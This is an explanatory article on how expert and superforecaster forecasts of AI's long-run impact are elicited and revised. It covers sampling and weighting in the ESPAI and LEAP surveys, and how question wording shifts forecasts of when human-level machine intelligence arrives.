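# How expert and superforecaster estimates of AI's long-run impact are elicited, and how they change

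## What is being estimated, and who is asked

Forecasts of the long-run impact of artificial intelligence (AI) are numerical judgments about how AI will change society over the coming decades. Researchers collect many of them by questionnaire, asking AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and people with proven forecasting records for a probability, a date or a range. This is a form of elicitation, which means turning a person's belief into a stated probability or range. Food-safety agencies and health services also use elicitation. Researchers use it for AI largely because they have nothing better. Trends in computing power, economic models and comparisons with past technologies each cover part of the question, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) concede in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that nobody has an established method for making such judgments well.

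### Probabilities and percentiles

The probability that "machines will outperform people at every task by 2047" expresses a degree of belief. It can't be found by counting outcomes, as a probability about dice can, because the event will happen once or not at all. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of a coin that has landed but is hidden under a hand. "50% heads" describes the speaker's ignorance of how it landed, and means that the speaker would accept a bet on heads at even odds. Likewise, someone who gives an event 20% should think it fair to stake $1 on it to win $4.

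Forecasting tournaments offer the best reply to the philosophers and economists, including John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, who have doubted that such numbers mean anything for unique events. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran yearly tournaments on questions such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the results of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. The team's combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. Rounding the best forecasters' numbers to the nearest ten percentage points made them less accurate, so even small differences carried information.

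Testing a person's probability forecasts takes many forecasts, because no single outcome can prove a forecast of 70% wrong. Of all the events to which the person gives 70%, about seven in ten should happen. Geopolitics provides enough questions to run this test within a few years. The long-run effect of AI is one outcome, decades away, and this difference causes most of the problems with the estimates.

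Estimates given in words would be worse than numerical ones. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the chance of success of the planned Bay of Pigs invasion at roughly 30%, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". According to Mellers and colleagues, the officer who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy apparently read the phrase more optimistically.

Many questions are about a quantity rather than a yes or no, and forecasters usually answer them with percentiles. Suppose a taxi driver is taking a passenger to Heathrow. She thinks the trip is as likely to take more than 40 minutes as less, so 40 is her 50th percentile, or median. If it takes less than 40, she thinks it is equally likely to take less than 35 or between 35 and 40, so 35 is her 25th percentile. The same reasoning for trips longer than 40 minutes gives her a 75th percentile of 50. These three percentiles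 divide the possible journey times into four ranges, each with a one-in-four chance. The upper ranges are wider because traffic can delay a taxi by far more than an empty road can speed it up.

The journey example comes from *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), in which the statistician Anthony O'Hagan used it to show why quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles) are safer to ask for than wider limits. He asked people on his training courses for a time they were 95% sure the journey would not exceed and a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed, varying the order. Whichever question came first, the answers to it averaged about 90 minutes. People seem to interpret both requests as "very likely", and in some studies the ranges they called 95% certain contained the true value only about 65% of the time. But quartiles give no direct information about outcomes to which a forecaster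 assigns, say, a 2% chance, and with AI those outcomes include some of the most serious.

In one AI question of this type, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The question was part of the institute's monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose first results appear in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The experts' median answers for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 9%, 18% and 28%. A forecaster who gave exactly those answers would see a one-in-four chance that the share ends at 9% or lower and a one-in-four chance that it ends above 28%. That range describes one person's uncertainty. Disagreement between the experts is separate, but here it happened to be similar: a quarter of them put their own median at 9% or below, and another quarter at 30%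 or above.

The unknown quantity can also be a date. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked respondents by what year they would put the probability that a certain kind of machine exists at 10%, 50% and 90%, which amounts to asking for three percentiles of its arrival date. The machine may never arrive, however, and 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never" for the 90% point.

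### Experts and superforecasters

In this literature, a domain expert is someone researchers select for their knowledge of AI or its effects. Grace and colleagues invited people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, while LEAP also recruits economists, industry staff and policy analysts. AI researchers are an obvious group to ask because they know the technology and have watched it progress. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that also affect what happens.

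The average estimate from a poll of experts also depends heavily on which experts are asked. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups for the chance that human-level machines would turn out extremely bad for humanity, in the sense of an existential catastrophe. The average was 18% among people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 24% among those at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 6% among members of the Greek AI association, and 8% among the most-cited authors in the field. The groups were small, and the two conference groups knew the organisers of the survey, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

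A superforecaster is a person selected for accuracy, and LEAP follows the selection rule given by Murphy and colleagues. Most superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of the IARPA tournament. The rest earned the title later through high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public website for geopolitical forecasting. Mellers and colleagues found that the superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, year after year. If the top 2% had simply been lucky, their scores should have slipped back towards the average in the following year. Among all forecasters in their project, revising often was the strongest behavioural sign of accuracy.

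Some of this skill may come from the setting. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the Good Judgment team's own account, concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", and the organisers had placed them in elite teams. A superforecaster who works alone on a questionnaire about 2040 lacks a team's help and must wait many years to learn how accurate the answers were.

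The larger doubt is whether superforecasters' skill extends to distant questions about AI. They proved themselves mostly on geopolitical questions with near deadlines, and many have no special knowledge of AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, take this as a sign that short-term skill may not carry over to distant, transformative events. That is possible, but the disagreement alone does not show which side was wrong.

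Other fields have firmer guidance on whom to ask. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends choosing people with substantive knowledge of the quantity in question over people with training in probability and statistics. But clinicians can learn from seeing their patients recover or die, while nobody has seen a society absorb transformative AI. Subject knowledge is therefore a weaker reason for choosing someone here than in medicine, and there is a good case for asking both groups and reporting their answers separately.

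The choice of group sometimes makes a large difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study on whether AI could soon lead to as much progress in two years as there was in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The gap is smaller on most LEAP questions, where Murphy and colleagues describe the two groups as largely in agreement, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress.

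### When, how much, and good or bad

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't specify what the AI can do. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Later forecasters have often taken it to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, or the automation of a substantial fraction of mental work. "Long-run impact" is broader and covers any effect AI has on society over decades, large or small, good or bad.

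Surveys pursue three different targets under this heading, and an answer to one cannot stand in for an answer to another.

The first is when a capability arrives. The usual milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although its definition has changed. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition, requiring unaided machines that do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to think of feasibility rather than adoption, so a machine that exists in one laboratory and that no company has bought would count.

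A second target is the size of AI's effect. LEAP asks its panel to compare AI in 2040 with past technologies, and in 2025 the experts gave on average a 32% chance that it would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. A technology's effect can come long after its arrival. In American manufacturing, as Sarma and colleagues recall, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so that lag may be a poor guide to AI, but arrival and effect are still separate things to forecast. AI researchers typically forecast the capability, while economists forecast the transformation of the economy. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

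The third target is whether the effect is good or bad. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. On average they gave 24% to extremely good, 28% to good on balance, 17% to neutral, 13% to bad on balance and 18% to extremely bad. When Grace and colleagues put a similar question to a much larger group in 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, which makes them hard to class as optimists or pessimists.

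Respondents to both questionnaires were told to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, but people who quote the figures tend to omit this condition. A respondent who thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of ending extremely badly if it does, puts the overall chance of a catastrophe from HLMI at 8%.

### Asking again: fresh samples and panels

To measure how opinion changes, researchers can repeat a survey with a new sample each time (a repeated cross-section) or with the same people (a panel).

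An invented example shows why the choice matters. Five researchers expect HLMI in 2035, 2040, 2060, 2070 and 2080, so their median is 2060. A year later the surveyor asks five other researchers from the same field, who answer 2035, 2040, 2045, 2070 and 2080. The median is now 2045, fifteen years earlier, although nobody has changed their mind. The median can also stay the same when people make large revisions, for example if one person moves from 2040 to 2060 and another moves from 2060 to 2040.

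Large samples make it unlikely that an apparent shift in opinion comes from chance differences in who was surveyed. They do not help when the population itself changes, as it does in a young field where newcomers with different views can move the average. Even when people have changed their minds, a repeated cross-section cannot distinguish a small revision by everyone from a large one by a few. Only a panel, which surveys the same people each time, shows who moved and how far. It also lets researchers compare each revision with the reasons that person gave before and after.

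Panels lose members over time. In LEAP, the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds. Those who stay think about AI forecasts every month and can see how others answered, so they may become less representative of their profession. A fresh sample avoids both problems, so it better shows what a field believes at a given moment.

### The main studies

Polls on the subject predate the current series. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take for computers to show adult human-level intelligence.

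Müller and Bostrom ran their survey in 2012 and 2013 to find out what experts believed about the timing and risks of HLMI. They chose questions that others could repeat later.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a project of the research group AI Impacts, followed in 2016, with further rounds in 2022 and 2023. It asks researchers who publish at leading AI venues when machines will reach a long list of milestones and what the consequences will be. Grace and colleagues report the 2023 round. ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, though analysts have matched some 2022 respondents to their 2016 answers.

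In the 2022 XPT, experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity, argued about them and revised their forecasts. The aim was to see whether argument would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together.

LEAP began in June 2025 and is due to run monthly for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues call it the first continuous panel of AI experts. They mix questions that resolve within months with questions about 2030 and 2040, so that a forecaster's record on the early questions may help readers judge that person's longer-range forecasts.

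## Choosing the forecasters and correcting for who replies

Researchers who survey experts first define the population whose views they want. They then list as many of its members as they can find (the list is called a sampling frame) and invite some or all of the people on it. Some kinds of people reply more often than others, so researchers finally check for this imbalance and correct it where possible. Later steps can't fix earlier mistakes, so if the list contains the wrong people, the answers are of little use even if everyone on it replies.

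### Building the list

ESPAI has the simpler sampling frame. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Anyone can repeat this procedure, and the organisers can't use it to favour people whose views they like. But it treats recent publication as the measure of expertise, so it includes doctoral students with one co-authored paper and leaves out economists who study automation and engineers whose companies keep their research secret.

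Murphy and colleagues wanted LEAP to draw on the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI. No register of these people exists, so the researchers gathered names from many sources and sorted them into four groups.

| Group | Main sources of names | People in the frame | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Most-cited AI authors; authors of top-rated conference papers | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
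| Economics | Most-cited authors on technology and growth; a standing panel of prominent US economists; people at events on the economics of AI | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | Contributors to leading AI models; technical staff at heavily funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | Research staff at think tanks that work on AI | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

The four lists hold 4,013 people in total, of whom 280, or 7%, completed at least one survey. The full expert panel is larger, at 339, probably because it includes people who joined on a colleague's recommendation. The researchers had asked invitees to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This was a sensible precaution, since people otherwise tend to recommend those who agree with them.

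Murphy and colleagues also made choices in building this frame. They added names wherever early replies were scarce, but kept the original list's composition as the standard for a representative sample. On that list, 60% of people live in North America and 14% in Asia, so even a sample that matched it perfectly would contain few of the people who build AI in China.

LEAP also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. The researchers invited 67 superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., which maintains the list of them, and 60 took part. The public group has about 1,400 people. Most of them had put sustained effort into earlier studies by the same institute, so even after weighting by age, income, education and party, they are probably more patient with forecasting questions than the average American.

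### Getting people to reply

Many experts ignore surveys, so before the main 2023 round of ESPAI, the organisers tested whether payment would raise the response rate. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that they offered a reward to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered a reward replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers then offered everyone $50. They also sent at least four reminders. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question, and 95% of those respondents reached the end of the survey.

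A 15% response rate is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite a review of 199 online surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. Still, most researchers did not reply, and the average answer would be misleading if their views differed from those of the people who did reply.

LEAP's rate is lower partly because it takes more time. ESPAI takes respondents about 15 minutes, once, whereas LEAP asks experts to complete a survey every month, each meant to take 30 to 40 minutes. LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year, or about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy. Superforecasters get about $83 per survey and members of the public get $8. Time spent did not track pay, though, since in the first three waves the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the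 public 29. These figures are probably too low, because the timer stopped whenever a respondent left the page, even to look something up.

### Weighting the answers

Compared with LEAP's frame, too few of its respondents worked at the top AI labs and too many had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that aims to direct resources to where they will improve the world and that takes a strong interest in risks from AI. Both differences could plausibly affect the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues defined ties to the movement broadly, counting, for instance, anyone whose employer had received money from it and anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.

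| Trait | Frame | Respondents | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |

The researchers corrected these differences by raking, a standard method in opinion polling that gives some people's answers more weight than others'. Suppose that in a sample of 100 respondents, 28 have ties to Effective Altruism, 8 work at top labs, and nobody belongs to both groups. To bring the 28 down to 14% of the weighted total, each of them gets a weight of 14/28, or 0.5, while everyone else gets 86/72, or about 1.19.

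The 8 lab employees now make up about 9.6% of the weighted sample, but their target is 18%. Multiplying their weights by about 1.88 raises their share to the target, and multiplying everyone else's by about 0.91 keeps the total at 100. But that second step lowers the Effective Altruism group's share to 12.7%, which is below its target. So the procedure adjusts the weights for the first trait again and repeats the cycle until all the shares stop changing. LEAP's version covers eight traits, including age, gender, education and years of experience. It also gives each of the four expert groups a quarter of the total weight, although policy experts make up about a third of the panel.

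The correction halved the influence of people with ties to Effective Altruism but made little difference to the panel's overall forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted medians for every forecast in the first three waves. Among experts, the typical shift was zero and the largest was 0.38 of a standard deviation, or about two-fifths of the usual spread between forecasters on that question.

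Weighting can correct only for traits that the researchers recorded. Suppose half of all lab employees give some milestone an 80% chance and the other half give it 40%, so their average is 60%. If the more confident half are busier and make up only a quarter of the lab respondents, the respondents' average will be 50%. Raking would then more than double the weight of this unrepresentative group, which would correct the share of lab employees in the sample but leave their average forecast at 50%. The stability of LEAP's results is good evidence that the recorded traits did not distort them, but it provides no evidence about unmeasured motives for replying. Those motives could have had a considerable effect, since only 3.5% of the industry list took part.

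### Checking for bias in ESPAI

ESPAI's published forecasts weight all respondents equally. Instead of adjusting the weights, its organisers have looked for bias in who responds. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Compared with the average invitee, people in industry were 61% as likely to respond, women 66% as likely, authors with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%.

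Most of these traits had little connection with people's forecasts, but respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. If people in Asia had responded at the normal rate, the overall forecast would probably have been slightly earlier. The shortage of senior researchers seems to matter less. According to AI Impacts, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly, compared with 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations and 48% of those with at least 20 years in their field.

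Critics worry more that opinion itself affects who replies. Researchers who fear a catastrophe may be keener to answer a survey about the future of AI, and with a response rate of 15%, this could skew the results. If half of all researchers were worried and replied at a rate of 20%, while the other half replied at 10%, the overall rate would be 15% and two-thirds of the respondents would be worried. A gap of this size is plausible, because the less willing half would be responding at 67% of the average rate, much like the women and the highly cited authors in the organisers' own comparison.

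In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader, Katja Grace, argues that its best-known result, a median 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, is not explained by worried people being more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and few people left once they had seen the questions. Her strongest evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have joined out of concern about the subject.

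This is a good defence of the 5% median. It is weaker for other figures, because people who are more interested in the subject tend to give higher estimates. In the 2023 results, those who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%. If they were overrepresented among the respondents, the average estimate, or the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance, could be too high even though the median is sound.

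### When respondents leave

Expert completions fell by 23% between LEAP's first two waves, but by only 4% at the next wave. We would expect this pattern if many people tried the survey once and found it too much work. The later losses were uneven, at 7% among policy experts and under 2% among economists. Giving each group a quarter of the weight stops this from tilting the panel towards economics, but it can't correct for bias within a group if the people who leave think differently from those who stay.

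Dropouts can hide a change in opinion when the researchers repeat their questions, which they plan to do once a year. For example, 100 experts might give an event an average chance of 40%, with the 23 who later drop out averaging 50% and the 77 who stay averaging 37%. If those 77 raise their average to 40% a year later, the two published averages will be identical, even though the people who stayed have moved up by three percentage points. Comparing only the people who answered both times reveals the change, but it leaves out the dropouts, who might have moved in a different direction.

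ESPAI draws a new sample for each round, so it can't lose panel members between rounds, but the rounds differ in other ways. The number of respondents rose from 352 in 2016 to 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round. Only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023, so selective dropout could have affected answers near the end of the 2022 questionnaire more. The organisers also expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample, so the expansion probably explains little of the change between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

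### Whose expertise counts

Even a perfect sample may not contain the right people to ask. The case for superforecasters is that much of their skill seems general, since it lasted for years across varied subjects. They also work hard at unfamiliar questions. In LEAP, 47% of their written explanations exceeded 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. Subject knowledge does not replace this skill, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that subject-matter experts have often forecast poorly.

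However, a good record on elections and wars may reflect habits that fail when a technology has few precedents. Starting from how often similar events have happened is usually wise, but it misleads if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Murphy and colleagues cite a follow-up to the XPT in which short-term accuracy had no correlation with long-term beliefs. That result leaves open whether skill carries over to distant questions, but readers of the study could not have used short-term accuracy to choose between the optimists and the pessimists.

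In LEAP, the answers of experts and superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of the forecasts relevant to the speed of AI progress. Superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. Some of the gaps were large. The median expert thought driverless vehicles would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of the sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

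Superforecasters are not reliably more cautious than experts, as a spring 2026 survey also shows. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

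A separate objection is that AI researchers are not experts on society. How quickly hospitals adopt a diagnostic system, or how wages change when software can do office work, depends on law, institutions and markets, and computer scientists have no special training in these. If this mattered much for the forecasts, LEAP's economists and policy experts should have answered differently from its computer scientists and industry staff, but they mostly did not. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of expert groups on every relevant forecast and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

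The result weakens the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and company employees are enthusiastic. But each group had only about 70 to 120 members, so moderate differences could have gone undetected. Many of the economists were also on the list because they study AI or technology, which economists who consider AI unimportant are less likely to do. The comparison also covers only how far AI will progress and spread. On how dangerous it will be, the groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave very different answers, and those groups differed less in academic discipline than in which conferences they attended and which societies they belonged to.

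## Wording questions about when transformative AI arrives

The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked about human-level machines in two ways that should have produced nearly the same answer, but the answers were 69 years apart. LEAP has also had trouble with wording, and its first report misdescribed the answers to one of its broadest questions.

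### Every task or every occupation

The ESPAI organisers asked one random group of respondents about HLMI, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked a smaller random group about the "full automation of labor". An occupation counts as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. The organisers told both groups to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

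| Question | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. This holds even for a job like surgery, because deciding which procedures a patient needs is also a task. If anything, machines should be able to do every job before they can do every task, because some tasks belong to no occupation. The gap between the two forecasts also exceeded sixty years in both earlier rounds, so it is not an accident of one sample.

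Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap, but they list several differences between the questions that could have contributed. Only the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who expect a war or an economic collapse to interrupt research would therefore give a later date for full automation.

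The raw answers suggest that possible disruption to science explains little of the gap between the two forecasts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, but gave full automation only a 10% chance within 50. If the two are the same event and disruption is the only reason the answers differ, the answers imply that science has at most a one-in-five chance of escaping major disruption, because 10% is a fifth of 50%. It seems unlikely that the typical AI researcher is that pessimistic.

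The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest case will probably give a later date for full automation. Computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 answers, so many respondents chose work much like their own. Science had 77 answers and healthcare had 56.

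These choices are some evidence against another explanation on the list, that people think of physical work when they consider occupations but forget it when they consider tasks. If that were true, plumbers and electricians would probably dominate the answers.

Respondents may also have read full automation as requiring employers to adopt the machines, despite the organisers' instruction meant to rule out that reading. Sarma and colleagues made this mistake in a review written for decision-makers, describing the full-automation estimate as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability. An experiment could separate these explanations by, for example, asking half the sample the occupation questions before the HLMI question.

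The same survey also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they joined it. If five years of work had covered a quarter of the distance, another fifteen at the same pace would complete it. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because reaching human level in one research area is a smaller achievement than reaching it in all of them.

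Readers of the news rarely learn that there are two dates. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date has received far more coverage than the full-automation date, although the survey's organisers gave both equal prominence in their paper. Their earlier report, AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), led with the HLMI date and acknowledged that leaving out the full-automation answers biased that date.

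Adamczewski combines the two questions into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also changed the method of averaging, so 2073 is not the midpoint of the published dates. A single forecast prevents people from choosing whichever date suits them. But 2073 is a compromise between two answers that cannot both be right, and a reader who sees only the compromise cannot tell how unstable the underlying opinions are. It seems better to report both published dates together.

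### Supplying the year or supplying the probability

Questions about arrival come in two main forms. In the fixed-year form, respondents estimate the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 or 40. In the fixed-probability form, they estimate how many years it will take for the probability of HLMI to reach a given level, such as 10%, 50% or 90%.

The form of the question should make no difference to a person with settled beliefs. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40 should answer "40 years" when asked when the chance reaches 50%. To test this, ESPAI's organisers randomly assigned each respondent to one form and kept them on it throughout to avoid confusion. Adamczewski gives the median raw answers.

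| Question | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within fixed periods |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

The typical respondent put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away when asked to name a year for a given probability, and 40 years away when asked to name a probability for a given year. Grace and colleagues find the same doubling when they combine everyone's full answers, from 17 years (2040) in the fixed-probability form to 34 years (2057) in the fixed-year form. The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two forms equal weight.

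The effect also appears for nearer, more familiar milestones. When respondents named the year in which retail sales work would have a 50% chance of being automatable, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. But others, who were asked for the probability that it would be automatable by 2043, gave a median answer of only 50%.

A plausible explanation is that the wording of each form suggests an answer. A respondent asked for the year when the chance reaches 90% has to imagine the machine arriving at some point, and "never" feels like a refusal to answer. A respondent asked about the next ten years can write zero, as at least half did for full automation. Neither form is known to be more accurate, so averaging them is reasonable. But anyone comparing the 2047 date with the result of a survey that used only one form should expect a difference of several years from the wording alone.

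The 17-year gap between the forms is larger than the 13 years by which the combined HLMI date moved between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The organisers used the same mixture of forms both times, so the movement didn't come from the difference between forms. AI Impacts explains in its methodological FAQ that it keeps several versions of its questions because early rounds showed how sensitive the answers were to wording, and that it keeps the wording almost identical from round to round so that changes in the answers can't come from changes in the questions.

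This policy also preserves mistakes. The other fixed-year questions use periods of 10, 20 and 50 years, but the HLMI question uses 10, 20 and 40 because of an error in an earlier survey. The organisers kept the error to make the rounds easier to compare.

Survey designers test new questions by asking people to think aloud as they answer. These interviews can reveal when a respondent is thinking about adoption but the question is about feasibility. They can't show which of two well-understood versions of a question more accurately measures what a person believes. Respondents may not even have a settled belief about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, since many researchers have probably never estimated a date before being surveyed.

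### Forecasting progress or forecasting a vote

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, contained three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, labeled "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress. In the rapid scenario, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that rarely solves hard problems in a new way.

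The panelists had to estimate what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made by then. They did not have to say how likely they thought each scenario was. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves about 49% for moderate. But in the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues presented the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

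A candidate's expected share of the vote is different from her probability of winning. An analyst who expects her to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win the election. Mistaking a share for a probability can also distort a forecast of AI progress.

Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance, with the other two scenarios grouped as a single alternative. If she thinks the researchers want her own view, she answers 23%.

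She might instead think they want the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. She then has to allow for the panel getting it wrong. Say she gives a 90% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" if progress has been rapid, and a 20% chance if it has not. Her answer is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or 36%. If she trusted the panel more, and gave only a 10% chance of a mistake in either direction, she would answer 28%.

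The researchers actually asked for the share of panelists who would choose "rapid". Perhaps she expects 86% of them to choose it if progress has been rapid and 20% if it hasn't. The average of those shares, weighted by her 23% probability of rapid progress, is 0.23 × 86 + 0.77 × 20, or 35%. She expects the vote to be close to either 86% or 20%, not 35%. Whether 35% is still her best answer depends on how the researchers score it.

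The same calculation works in reverse. If an expert with the same opinion of the panel answers 23%, she must think rapid progress has only about a 5% chance, because nearly all of her 23% comes from panelists she expects to choose "rapid" mistakenly. The published average could therefore reflect quite different beliefs about AI, depending on which question the panelists thought they were answering and how much they trusted one another's judgment.

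Some respondents misunderstood the question. It ran to three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel later said publicly that he had misread it. The report also describes the estimate inconsistently, as a probability of the scenario in the main text and as a probability about the panel's choice in a footnote.

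After critics pointed this out in late 2025, the institute corrected the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but no correction can show what each respondent had in mind.

Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, defended asking forecasters what the panel will say. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, leaving no agreed outcome against which to score a forecast of "rapid progress", but a panel vote has a definite result. Karger also gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's prediction of what his colleagues will say is more useful than his own opinion, and the researchers can reward him if he is right.

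Both are good reasons to ask about the panel, but weaker reasons to ask only about the panel, because a single number mixes a person's view of AI with their view of the other panelists. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance of happening and that everyone will recognise it if it does, or from someone who thinks the panel will split evenly whatever happens.

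The researchers could largely solve the problem by also asking panelists how likely they think each scenario is, and what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid. The first answer would show what panelists believe, and the researchers could score the second if progress did turn out to be rapid. However, the extra questions would make the survey longer, and tired respondents make mistakes too.

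A separate objection was that panelists had to distribute the votes among three scenarios, and even the slow one assumed considerable progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours, and can book a week's family holiday from a few prompts. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than most people. One critic put the chance of all this by 2030 at well below one in a thousand. The report printed the scenarios in full in an appendix, but its executive summary described the slow one as progress levelling off close to where it already stood, so someone who read only the summary would not have guessed that anyone could think it assumed much progress.

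One of the report's authors, who was not speaking for the institute, replied that "best matching" covers everything slower than the slow scenario and everything faster than the rapid one. He added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. For software, the critic's estimate now looks much too low. In May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the evaluation group METR found that a new Anthropic model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take human experts just over three hours. But the critic's point about design still holds, because labelling the least ambitious option "slow" may lead people to treat it as the minimum to expect. Readers also cannot tell from the answers whether a panelist expects the slow scenario or almost no progress.

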